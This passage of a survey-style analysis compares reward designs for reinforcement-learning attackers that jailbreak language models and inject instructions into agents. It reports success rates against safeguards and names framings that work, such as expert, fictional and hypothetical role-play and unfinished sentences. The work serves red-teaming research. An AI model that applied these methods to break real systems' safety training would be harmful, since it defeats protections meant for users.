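Their tests with safeguards, which are separate models that block harmful prompts and responses, support the view better. Safeguards make successful attacks rarer, and the dense reward outperformed the sparse one in every pairing of a target with a safeguard. But these runs were expensive, so the researchers stopped them after 10,000 steps. The results may therefore show only that the attacker learned faster with the dense reward, and it might have done as well with the sparse one in a longer run.

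They also tried adding a bonus of 10 or 20 to the dense reward, which the attacker earned once per episode if the average similarity passed a threshold. The bonus was very large compared with the dense reward, which is at most 1 per step, but it did not improve the results on any target, and on Qwen the attacker did slightly better without it. In another test, they subtracted 1 from the similarity at every step, which made the attacker worse. If all episodes have the same length, this subtraction lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged. In that case, the drop in performance must come from how the attacker learns, which the shaping theorem doesn't cover.

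A more basic weakness of the comparison is that both rewards and the success measure use the same similarity score. According to the paper's appendix, the sparse reward also checks for refusal words, so an attacker trained on it was optimizing almost the same measure used to judge its success. The appendix also defines the dense reward as the highest similarity among the questions attacked together, while the main text uses the average. Under the appendix's definition, a template that gets one close answer and refusals on every other question earns as much as one that works on all of them.

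On Qwen, responses to the dense-trained attacker had an average similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.65 for the sparse-trained one. If the main text's definition is correct, the dense-trained attacker did worse on the quantity its reward was meant to increase. The researchers warn that a dense reward can trap an attacker where similarity is fairly high but no attack succeeds, and this may have happened here.

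They did not measure diversity. One template could account for all the successes in a run, so the table shows how often each reward led to success but not whether the two rewards led to different failures.

### Partial credit from a judge

*David vs. Goliath* comes closer to addressing that question by removing the judge's coherence rating from the reward in one test. The attacker has no tools and must persuade a tool-using agent to take a forbidden action. The researchers tested the attacker on 41 new tasks, with 100 attempts at each, and averaged its success rates across tasks.

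| Measure | With the judge's rating | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 80.4% | 63.6% |
| Attempts that met a refusal | 10.0% | 14.9% |

The second row is the most relevant. The success rate drops from 80.4% to 63.6%, which is equivalent to losing about seven of the 41 tasks. The judge's rating may therefore have helped the attacker break tasks that it otherwise could not, although the lower rate could also mean that the attacker was only less reliable on the same tasks.

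One reason for caution is that the attacker with the judge's rating could send up to three messages per conversation in training, while the one without it could send only one. The researchers consider this harmless because one-message and three-message attackers performed similarly in another comparison, with peak success rates of 73.1% and 77.4%. But that 4.3-point gap is about half the 8.5-point effect they attribute to the rating.

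The tasks are also variations on a smaller set of scenarios, made by changing details such as file names, so seven extra tasks might include no new failure class. The researchers kept only tasks on which an untrained attacker had succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. This excludes failures that the untrained attacker never finds, which matter most to the case for dense feedback.

*Learning to Inject*, by Chen and colleagues, describes AutoInject, a system that gives partial credit by comparing attacks. It trains a new attacker for each pair of a user's task and an injected instruction, with at most 260 attempts. After each attempt, a second language model compares the new attack with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective.

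The full reward is 0.7 for a successful injection, plus 0.3 if the agent also completes the user's task, plus the comparison score times a weight $\gamma$. The weight starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 once the attacker has used half its attempts. This schedule can change which of two attacks earns more. At the start, a failed attack that lets the agent complete the user's task and gets a comparison score of 0.9 earns $0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.02$, while a successful attack that disrupts the user's task and gets a comparison score of 0.3 earns $0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.94$. In the second half, the failed attack earns 0.39 and the successful one earns 0.73.

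Chen and colleagues removed the comparison score, the training or both to see what each contributes. They used AgentDojo's banking tasks. The success rate is the share of task pairs for which the target carried out the injected instruction.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
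| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The comparison score added less than three points on the easy target and almost 12 on the hard one, which is consistent with partial credit mattering most when successes are rare. It did little without training, so it seems to help mainly as a reward rather than as a way of picking the best attack.

However, the comparing model is given only the attacks, not the target's responses. It favors attacks that look effective to another language model, so a strange-looking attack that nearly worked could score badly. The search is also narrow, because every attack begins with the same hand-written message and the attacker adds at most 30 tokens.

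Some of the attacks that worked on the most task pairs ended in near-nonsense. One such ending worked on 70 of 949 pairs against Gemini-2.5-flash. Chen and colleagues think this ending may have come from the examples in the attacker's instructions. If so, both the examples and the reward helped determine which failure the attacker found.

### Making the target easier

A tester can also leave the reward alone and weaken the target. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each target into a version that rarely refuses. They mixed that version with the original in different proportions to make a series of targets, from the weakest to the original. The attacker moves on to the next target when a group of its attacks reaches an average judge score of 60 out of 100. Because the last target is the original, the final reward gives no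 credit for beating a weaker one.

They chose goals that suit the question well. All were requests for instructions on making dangerous or illegal substances, and an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed against the original target in thousands of attempts. The weakened target readily gave those instructions, which shows that the original had the knowledge.

They compared the curriculum with direct training against the original target and with PRBO, a dense proxy reward from earlier work by Chowdhury and colleagues. PRBO scores a weakened target's responses, adjusting for how likely the original target would be to give them.

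In the first experiment, Burzyński and colleagues trained each attacker on one goal, using four goals for each of three targets: gpt-oss-120b, and Gemma-4-31B with and without reasoning. An attack succeeded only if the judge gave the response the full 100 points, and they averaged the success rate over 256 attacks from each of three runs. The curriculum had the highest average in all 12 cases. Its average ranged from 26% to 61% against gpt-oss-120b and from below 1% to 50% against Gemma. Direct training had any success in only one case, and PRBO had clear success in only one.

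This is the best evidence that changing the feedback can help attackers find failures that they miss with a sparse reward. But it doesn't show that a denser score is enough, since PRBO is dense and mostly failed. PRBO's attackers often kept refusing to write attacks. Training them beforehand not to refuse fixed that problem, but only one of three runs then succeeded on the goal that Burzyński and colleagues examined more closely.

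The results changed when a single attacker trained on eight goals together. These are the average success rates on 39 other goals:

| Training | Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |

PRBO now did best, and direct training against gpt-oss-120b did slightly better than the curriculum. Burzyński and colleagues think a mixture of goals can act as a curriculum by itself, because the attacker applies what it learns from the easy goals to the hard ones. If that is right, a tester can sometimes overcome a sparse reward just by choosing goals of varied difficulty.

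These success rates depend on a strict automated judge, gpt-oss-120b, which was also a target. Other judge models agreed with its pass-or-fail verdicts in 78% to 90% of cases. They tended to score gpt-oss-120b's own responses lower than it did, so the success rates of attacks on it may be too high.

### Whether easy targets favour shared failures

Giving credit for beating an easy target could replace one bias with another, by favouring failures that the easy and hard targets share. Wen and colleagues' reward has this bias. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, so the reward is the fraction of targets beaten. Strategy A always beats the easy target and beats the hard one once in five attempts. Strategy B never beats the easy target but always beats the hard one. A earns an average of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6$, while B earns only 0.5. The reward will therefore push the attacker towards A, although B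 is five times as effective against the target that the tester cares about.

With $\alpha = 0.9$, A earns 0.28 and B earns 0.9. In theory, the attacker loses little early guidance, because when no attempt in a group breaks the hard target, GRPO computes the same advantages whether breaking the easy target earns 0.1 or 0.5. A high weight on the hard target could therefore keep the benefit of the easy target and remove most of the bias.

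Wen and colleagues' test results show that partial credit does not limit an attacker to failures its targets share. Their attackers broke Llama, the easy target, on 74% to 100% of the test goals, whichever hard target they had trained against. But the attacker trained against Claude-3.5-Sonnet succeeded on 83 of 100 goals with Claude and 74 with Llama, so Claude failed on at least nine goals where Llama did not. The attacker trained against both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini succeeded on 72 goals with GPT-5 and only 29 with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 therefore failed on at least 43 goals where GPT-5-mini did not, which makes the smaller model a poor guide to GPT-5's failures.

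Models in the same family can differ just as much. The attacker in *David vs. Goliath* trained against the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and reached 67.0% against it, but 19.3% against the 14-billion version and 14.4% against the 72-billion version.

Weakened copies of the target should be safer guides than separate models, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, rely on a stronger assumption. They fine-tune a copy of the target on harmful answers and give an attack 0 if the copy resists, 1 if only the copy fails, and 2 if both fail. They assume that every attack that breaks the target also breaks the copy. An attack that breaks only the target therefore gets 0, whereas RL-Hammer would still give it $\alpha$.

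Liu and colleagues note that their reward doesn't have the potential-based form, so it matters which weakened copy of the target they use. To choose one, they weaken the target step by step and look for attacks that break one copy but fail on a later, weaker one. When such attacks suddenly become common, they stop and use the last copy before the jump. Still weaker copies did not lead to better attacks.

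They also measured diversity, which the other comparisons in this section did not. Their attacker writes general strategies, and a separate model applies these to each goal. They added the copy's verdict to ordinary reinforcement learning and tested the effect on ten targets. The success rate is the average for the 100 best strategies on new harmful requests, and the figures are averages over the ten targets. For the last row, they defended the target against the strategies from the first round and attacked again.

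| Measure | Target's verdict only | With the copy's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, first round | 18.1% | 26.0% |
| Similarity between strategies | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Success rate after the defence | 14.4% | 35.6% |

The denser reward raised the first-round success rate on all ten targets, but it made the strategies more alike on seven of them. This is consistent with the copy's verdict steering the attacker towards a smaller set of shared weaknesses, though the average change is small.

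The last row is doubtful evidence for the wider "vulnerability coverage" that the published version, *Auto-RT* (2026), attributes to the method. The row seems to favour the denser reward, since an attacker that still succeeds after the defence may have found new strategies. But the attacker's success rate was higher after the defence than before it on eight of the ten targets. A defence that worked should have lowered that rate, so the increase may partly reflect a weak defence.

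In Burzyński and colleagues' curriculum, any bias towards shared failures would have to come from habits the attacker forms in the early stages, because the last stage rewards only success against the original target. Such habits can matter, since with three targets in the series instead of six, the attacker reached the original target in all three runs but failed against it. But the attacker can also change its approach during training, and in one successful run the researchers examined, it moved from openly hostile scenarios to academic and educational ones as the target became harder. Even so, attackers from separate runs with different goals ended up with similar strategies, often giving the target the role of an expert or teacher.

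## The view that reward maximisation narrows the search whatever the signal

Toxicity scores, judge ratings and partial credit measure different things, but an attacker trained on any of them maximises its reward by repeating whatever scores best. On this view, that incentive causes most of the narrowing, so a more accurate judge or a denser reward would not prevent it. The most detailed evidence comes from attackers rewarded only for success.

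### Three runs rewarded only for success

Tava's first study, from November 2026, was an attempt to reproduce the loss of diversity that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. In its three 24-pass runs, the defender trained too, and the judge's 0-or-1 verdict was the only reward.

Tava's measure is attack diversity retention (ADR). It uses the eight attacks that the attacker writes for each of the 26 test goals. For goal $b$, let $d_b(u)$ be the average cosine distance between the embeddings of these attacks after $u$ updates. Then

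$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks on each goal are as spread out as they were before training. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, an ADR of 0.60. A fresh set of attacks from the same attacker gave 0.61. Tava decided in advance to call a run narrowed if its ADR and the whole 95% interval were below 0.75 and the attacker remained effective.

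All three runs met this criterion on fresh attacks at the end. The success rate below is the share of test goals on which the first attack beat the original, untrained defender.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after adjusting for attack length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success rate, before → after training | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
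| Share of successful training attacks in the largest strategy family | 79% | 63% | 32% |

ADR rose in both runs before it declined. In the first run it reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in the second it reached 1.66 after two. A tester who checked only the early attackers would have concluded that training made them more varied. Success rose throughout, so the usual measure of a red team's quality did not reveal the decline in variety.

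The length adjustment matters because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, and the attacks in two of the runs roughly doubled in length. After the adjustment, the intervals for all three runs extend above 0.75 but stay below 1. Tava also chose to stop training after seeing values below the threshold, which makes the final intervals look somewhat better than they should.

The last row of the table shows that ADR can detect when attacks have become more alike, but not whether the attacker has dropped whole strategies. The first and third runs have the same ADR, but hypothetical framing supplied 79% of the successes in one, while the other divided its successes among four families.

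### Searching the loop for a cause

Tava's follow-up compared three new runs that started from the same models and random seed. One trained the defender as before, one kept the target frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate. Tava considered six possible causes of the narrowing.

| Possible cause | Finding |
|---|---|
| The defender learns to block most attacks, so few kinds still work | The attacker also narrowed against a frozen target |
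| Some kinds of attack succeed more often than others | Present in all three runs, for unknown reasons |
| The reward makes successful kinds of attack more frequent | Consistent with the records, but not tested directly |
| Each update uses a random selection of at most 512 attacks, which could over-represent some kinds | Ruled out, because the selected attacks resembled the rest |
| A few very large updates trap the attacker | Ruled out as the main cause, because the attacker narrowed with small updates too |
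| Longer attacks lower ADR by themselves | A partial explanation, since adjusting for length raised the final ADR by 0.05 to 0.14 |

The clearest result came from the frozen target, where ADR had dropped to 0.496 by pass 12, against 0.891 with a trained defender. If the defender's training had caused the narrowing, freezing the target should have prevented or weakened it.

| Measure | Trained defender | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
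|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after pass 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after pass 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Test attacks that succeeded, pass 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Test attacks that succeeded, pass 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

By pass 24 the first two runs had almost the same ADR, so defender training seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six passes without preventing it. The delay might be longer with a stronger defender, since each defender update took only about 12 optimisation steps.

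The half-rate attacker's diversity looks well preserved at pass 12, but the attacker had learned little by then. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 50% to 60% of test attacks succeeded, the half-rate attacker's ADR averaged 0.71, between 0.64 for the frozen target and 0.87 for the trained defender. Slower training may therefore preserve diversity largely because it delays success.

Two other patterns suggest that the narrowing begins with the successes. In all 72 updates of the first study's runs, the successful attacks were closer together than valid attacks on the same goals were overall. In the new runs, the average distance between successful attacks was 7% to 30% smaller than between all valid attacks. A random subset would have the same average distance as the whole, so the smaller number of successes can't explain this.

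Tava also matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous pass. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. The advantage was about as large with a frozen target as with a trained one, and it didn't shrink noticeably after a defender update.

This evidence has large gaps. Each new run used one seed, and the ADRs of the first two runs differed by 0.16 by the first defender update, although their settings had been identical until then. One judge decided every success, and one encoder measured every distance. Above all, Tava never changed the reward, so the study shows where in the loop the narrowing appears but not that the reward causes it. The 10-to-15-point advantage could also come from the judge. If the HarmBench classifier favours certain kinds of reply, these results would support this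 view no better than the view that the proxy score selects the failures.

### How a small lead grows

The most common four-word opening in the run with a trained defender shows how a modest advantage can take over. Around passes 7 to 12 roughly a tenth of the attacks had the opening, and 35% of those succeeded, against 21% of the others. By the last few passes about 85% had it, and the success rates were 62% and 52%. Treating all attacks in a pass as one large group, GRPO's formula gives these average advantages:

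| Stage | Attacks with the common opening | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 7–12 | 10% | +0.30 | −0.03 |
| Last few passes | 85% | +0.03 | −0.17 |

These values are close to what Tava recorded. Attacks with the opening averaged +0.07 to +0.28 in passes 9 to 14, and attacks without it averaged −0.12 to −0.18 in passes 17 to 21. At first, the attacker learns to use the opening more. Once nearly every attack has it, the group's average is close to the opening's success rate. Training then mostly makes the alternatives less likely, although they still work about half the time.

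An attacker can also come to use one strategy more than another when neither is better. Suppose it uses strategy A for 25% of its attempts and strategy B for another 25%, both always work, and its other attempts always fail. In a group of 16 attempts, it would use each strategy four times on average, but the chance that it uses them equally often is only 14%. Say it uses A five times and B three times. Half the group succeeds, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

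As a simple model of learning, let the attacker keep a score for each strategy and choose strategies with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Each attempt adds 0.05 times its advantage to its strategy's score. A gains 0.25, B gains 0.15 and the failing attempts lose 0.40:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Failing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before the update | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
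| Share after the update | 33.9% | 30.7% | 35.4% |

The attacker now starts the next group with a preference for A that reflects only the earlier draw. Because it tries A more often, the drift between equally rewarded outcomes adds to this lead. In the example, the ratio of A to B should grow by about 2% in the next update. Random variation at that stage is about six times larger, so luck largely decides which strategy gets ahead. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares this to repeatedly drawing balls from an urn and adding more of the colours drawn. In the paper's toy model with three correct outputs and no KL penalty, GRPO settled on an arbitrary one of the three even when all had started out equally likely. Sinha and colleagues found a similar result in a small grid world with four equally rewarding regions, where GRPO put most of its probability on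 one region despite an entropy bonus.

When both strategies always work, the drift fades as failed attacks become rare, so one strategy's lead can stop changing before the other disappears. If one strategy succeeds more often, as in Tava's runs, the difference continues to provide a signal as long as some attacks fail.

Tava's records fit a combination of luck and real advantage. GRPO reinforces a lone success in a group especially strongly, which makes early luck more important. Groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates of the first study's runs, but only 2% to 8% in the last three. The attackers were still narrowing their search by then, so unless the early lone successes had a lasting effect, something else must have sustained the narrowing.

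Lochab and colleagues also made the kind of intervention that Tava's studies lack, though on mathematics problems. They kept the exact 0-or-1 check of each answer and the total push towards correct solutions, but gave more of that push to the rarer ones. On average, the share of a correct solution's formulas that appeared in no other correct solution rose from 0.182 to 0.215. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries rose by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in three models. Since the check didn't change, some of the lost variety must come from how GRPO divides its push among successes.

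### Why training misses the idealised optimum

A KL-penalised attacker that has finished learning should choose among equally rewarded attacks in the same proportions as before training. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why this doesn't contradict the view that reward maximisation narrows the search. Its theory of collapse identifies two biases in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

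The effect called reinforcement bias follows from the formula for the optimum. If the reward is correct for every output, a successful output gains probability in proportion to what it had before training. A common successful strategy therefore gains more percentage points than a rare one, but the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, so this bias alone does not narrow the mix of successes.

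Selection bias narrows the search. Gai and colleagues suppose that a model learns about success only from a sample of $N$ outputs, and that any output outside the sample counts as a failure. An output with starting probability $\pi_0$ appears in the sample with probability $1-(1-\pi_0)^N$. With 16 attempts, a strategy that the attacker uses 10% of the time has an 81% chance of appearing, and one that it uses 1% of the time has a 15% chance. If only the first appears, the attacker behaves as if the two had rewards of 1 and 0, and at $\beta=0.1$ the optimum almost eliminates the second.

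Repeated sampling reduces this risk for an attacker that shares what it learns across goals. Tava's attacker wrote 1,536 attacks per pass, so a strategy with a 1% share would have appeared about 15 times. The risk is greatest for strategies that suit only one or two goals.

Preserving the shares also requires equal rewards, but Tava's strategies succeeded at different rates. An attacker that could judge every possible text separately would pick out the texts that work within each strategy. An attacker that learns only broad habits, such as how to open, in effect receives each habit's average success rate as its reward. An advantage of 10 percentage points then multiplies a habit's odds relative to another by $e^{0.10/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$, but at Tava's setting of 0.005 it is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so even the optimum collapses almost completely onto the more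 successful habit.

The changing mix of strategies in Tava's first study suggests that unequal success rates mattered more than starting shares. Format transformation accounted for 53% of successful attacks in the first three updates and 16% in the last three, while hypothetical framing rose from 14% to 63%. If strategies had grown only because they were already common, format transformation would have grown instead. Hypothetical framing succeeded more often than average early on, making up 7% to 8% of attacks but 10% to 18% of successes.

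A direct check gives this explanation weaker support. In the first study's runs, Tava found almost no correlation between how over-represented a family was among successes and how much its share changed in the next pass (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). The correlations in the three later runs were 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30. In one of the earlier runs, attacks within each family grew more alike while the families became more evenly balanced, which suggests that an attacker can narrow within its strategies without abandoning any of them.

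A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so results on them are free of judge error. Gai and colleagues compared a model before and after GRPO training. The trained model's solve rate was 9.5 percentage points higher than the original's with one try per problem, but 3.8 points lower with 8,192 tries. Training had therefore made the model less likely to find some solutions that the original could reach.

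### A dense reward with a similar outcome

Tava's reward was sparse, so those runs alone can't show that density makes no difference. For comparison, Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, gives the attacker two graded rewards, each from GPT-4.1. One rates the target's reply for relevance, harm and detail. The other rates the attack for faithfulness to the goal, adherence to the strategy in the attacker's instructions, and coherence. Attackers that reason before writing get a third reward for their reasoning.

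The method normalises each reward separately within a group before combining them. If all the target's replies earn zero, the attacks' ratings can still differ, so far fewer groups provide no training signal. The attacker's KL penalty was also higher, at 0.1, which is 20 times Tava's. The attackers still settled on a few framings, mostly fictional ones.

This makes it unlikely that a sparse reward is necessary for collapse, but it is a poor test of whether reward density changes how much collapse occurs. AdvGRPO's second reward encourages the attacker to follow the strategy it was given, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not train with several different strategy instructions. Part of the dense reward may therefore have discouraged variety directly. They also report no diversity figure for the untrained attacker, so readers cannot calculate an ADR to compare with Tava's.

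They tried two remedies that act on token entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each next token is. One adds a bonus when entropy over the first five tokens falls below a limit. The other estimates how each token will affect entropy and rebalances the update to keep entropy stable. They trained three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps and had each write eight attacks per test goal. They counted an attack as successful if the HarmBench classifier judged the target's response harmful.

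| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower means more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks' wording more varied and their embeddings slightly more varied, but it lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they still found variations on a narrow set of fictional and professional framings. Raising the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent. Balancing entropy barely changed the success rate or the dominant strategy.

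Entropy per token barely falls when an attacker abandons most of its strategies. At 1.02 nats per token, a 100-token attack has a total entropy of roughly 102 nats, and a choice among seven equally likely strategies contributes at most $\ln 7\approx1.95$ of them. An attacker that kept only one strategy would therefore lose only about 0.02 nats per token, which it could make up by varying a few adjectives. The choice of strategy accounts for a larger share of the entropy in the first five tokens, which is presumably why the bonus concentrated on them, but the attacker can vary the wording there too.

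*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studies image generators whose noise schedule fixes their policy entropy, so training cannot reduce it. The images still lost diversity. In Lochab and colleagues' mathematics experiments, adding an entropy term lowered the diversity of formulas among correct solutions from 0.182 to 0.154.

Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus helps more when a problem has many solutions. It reduced performance over eight tries by 9% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 solutions, but improved it by 3.4% on an arithmetic game with an average of 15.7. A target with many weaknesses might resemble the arithmetic game. However, the bonus also spreads probability over attacks that fail, which may be why Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker became somewhat less successful.

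They suspect that the narrow attacks also left gaps in the defender trained alongside the attacker. The table shows the percentage of prompts in each benchmark that drew harmful content from the defender. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared. AdvGame is an earlier co-training method that uses preference comparisons instead of GRPO.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN |
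|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| After AdvGRPO with the 14B attacker | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |
| After AdvGame | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The defender clearly did worst on DAN, where training removed only 39% of the failures. Its result on WildJailbreak is less clearly poor, since its failure rate there fell by 75%, the same proportion as on HarmBench. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer the narrow attacks as a possible explanation, and AdvGame's better results on both sets are compatible with it. But AdvGame's whole training method is different, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not measure how varied its attackers were.

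### What a matched test would hold fixed

The studies by Tava and by Bullwinkel and colleagues together show that an attacker's search can narrow under either kind of reward. They used different judges, targets, penalties and measures of diversity, so their results can't show whether one kind narrows the search more. Testing that would take two sets of runs, one for each kind of reward, with the same attacker, frozen target, goals and number of attempts, as well as some less obvious precautions.

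- Both rewards should come from one judge's score. The dense attacker would receive the score itself, and the sparse one would receive 1 if the score passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Neither should get an extra reward for coherence or for following instructions.
- The KL penalty should have the same effective strength, which under GRPO depends on how much the rewards vary as well as on $\beta$.
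- The comparison should allow for silent groups. A sparse reward produces more of them, and an attacker that has learned from fewer groups may look diverse only because it has changed less.
- Testers should compare diversity at equal success rates and similar attack lengths. A comparison by number of updates alone would have flattered Tava's half-rate attacker at pass 12.
- A second judge should confirm the successes, and people should sort them into failure classes, since equal ADRs can conceal very different mixes of strategy.

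Comparing the rewards would require several seeds, though perhaps not many. Across Tava's first three runs, ADR had a standard deviation of about 0.03 over the last few updates. If that figure is typical, three runs with each reward could be enough to detect a difference of about 0.07. Early in training, the standard deviation was 0.16 or more, so three runs would be enough to detect only a very large difference.

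Equal ADRs for the two attackers at the same success rate would support the view that reward density has little effect on how much an attacker narrows its search. They might still have narrowed onto different failures, so the test also needs to sort the failures by class.

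## The view that attackers should be paid for novelty

An attacker repeats its best attack because the hundredth copy earns as much reward as the first. On this view, the tester should add a bonus that shrinks with repetition, so that attacks unlike earlier ones earn the most reward. Corso and colleagues used a dissimilarity reward in this way when searching for simulated crashes, and found kinds of failure that the original search had not returned. Crashes whose paths lie metres apart are usually different, but text is harder to compare because two texts can make the same attack without sharing a word.

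### Curiosity-driven red teaming

The leading methods of 2024 both paid for novelty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, adapted novelty bonuses, also called curiosity bonuses, from earlier reinforcement learning research. With $x$ for the attacker's input, $y$ for the attack and $z$ for the target's response, their attacker maximises

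$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(z)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(y\mid x)+\lambda_W B_W(y)+\lambda_C B_C(y)\right].$$

- $R(z)$ is the probability that the response is toxic, according to a classifier.
- The KL penalty has a very small weight, $\beta=0.001$.
- The entropy bonus, $-\lambda_E\log\pi(y\mid x)$ with $\lambda_E=0.01$, pays more for attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write.
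- $B_W$ is the word-overlap term. It is lower when more of the attack's short word sequences already occur in earlier attacks.
- $B_C$ is the embedding term. It is lower when the attack's embedding lies closer to those of earlier attacks.

Both novelty terms have a weight of 1. When the attacker writes instructions for a chatbot, the reward also includes a penalty for gibberish.

The earlier derivation for the KL penalty shows what the entropy bonus adds. If the novelty terms stay fixed, the optimal probability of an attack is proportional to

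$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,e^{r(y)/(\beta+\lambda_E)},$$

where $r(y)$ is the rest of the reward. With these weights the first exponent is 1/11. Two equally rewarded attacks that started at nine to one would therefore end at $9^{1/11}$ to one, or about 1.2 to one, whereas the KL penalty alone would keep them at nine to one. The bonus evens out the starting model's preferences among all texts, including nonsense, which may be why the gibberish penalty was useful. A reward gap of only 0.03 would still multiply an attack's odds by about 15.

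Unlike the entropy bonus, the two novelty terms also compare each attack with everything the attacker wrote earlier in training, so the reward for a trick falls as the attacker reuses it.

Hong and colleagues used a small attacker, the 137-million-parameter GPT-2. In one task, it received the first four words of a film review and added a few more meant to make another GPT-2 model continue with something toxic. In the other, it wrote instructions for two instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B. The researchers ran each method three times and measured success as the share of all attacks written during training that drew responses exceeding a toxicity threshold.

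On the film reviews, the curious attacker succeeded about as often as one trained on toxicity and the KL penalty alone, and its successful attacks were more varied in both wording and embeddings. On the instruction tasks, its attacks were both more varied and more successful at every threshold. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful attacks were harder to find on these tasks, so the extra exploration raised the success rate.

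They then tested the parts separately on the film reviews. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised embedding diversity and left word overlap unchanged. The word-overlap term improved both measures, and all three terms together gave the most diversity with little change in success. They also tried two simpler alternatives. A heavier KL penalty made the attacks more varied but less successful, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 produced much less varied attacks than curiosity did.

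These measures of diversity are close to the terms that the attacker was trained on, so some of the gain follows directly from the training objective. This affects the comparison with Casper and colleagues' bonus, which rewards variety in the target's responses. In the examples printed for Dolly, the attacker trained with that bonus asked nearly the same question repeatedly but drew varied responses. Hong and colleagues count this as a lack of diversity because they compare attacks. A tester looking for different kinds of harm might prefer to compare responses.

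The curious attacker's examples are less varied than its scores suggest. Five of the nine examples printed for Dolly are sexual requests. Hong and colleagues also noticed that the attacker sometimes exploited Dolly by leaving sentences unfinished, because the model tended to complete the text instead of following an instruction. Unfinished sentences can be about anything, so this one weakness can produce any number of attacks that look novel.

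Their best-known result concerns LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training. Its developers had reported no toxic responses on a standard test, but the curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts whose responses a classifier labeled toxic. Several of these responses look harmless. In one, the model politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gave this a 94% probability of being toxic. In another, which got 51%, the model denies that college football is a real activity. The novelty terms can't correct such mistakes and may lead an attacker to explore more of them.

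Sixteen people also tried to provoke the same model with a total of 100 prompts, and none got a response above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that automated red teaming is strong. If the attacker wrote about 40,000 prompts, as it did in the other instruction tests, its 196 successes amount to a rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 prompts would have a 61% chance of finding nothing.

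### Generated goals and a reward for style

Four OpenAI researchers put more of the variety in before training began. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the work as follows:

1. A language model writes thousands of goals, or extracts them from an existing collection of human attacks. For each goal it also writes a criterion, such as whether a text urges daily exercise.
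2. Each criterion becomes a rule-based reward. A language model reads the target's response and answers the yes-or-no question, and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes".
3. The attacker sees an example attack for its goal, which usually doesn't work, and earns more if its first attempt stays similar to the example.
4. The attacker then writes four more attacks for the same goal. It knows which earlier attempts worked, and it earns more for differing from them.

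The novelty reward in step 4 tries to ignore the goal and compare only style. The program takes the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and finds the directions that they span. It removes the part of each new attack's embedding that lies in those directions and treats the rest, $\phi_{\text{style}}$, as its style. The reward for attack $T$ is

$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos\left(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\right),$$

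where $p_t$ is an earlier attack on the same goal. The result is then rescaled across the batch.

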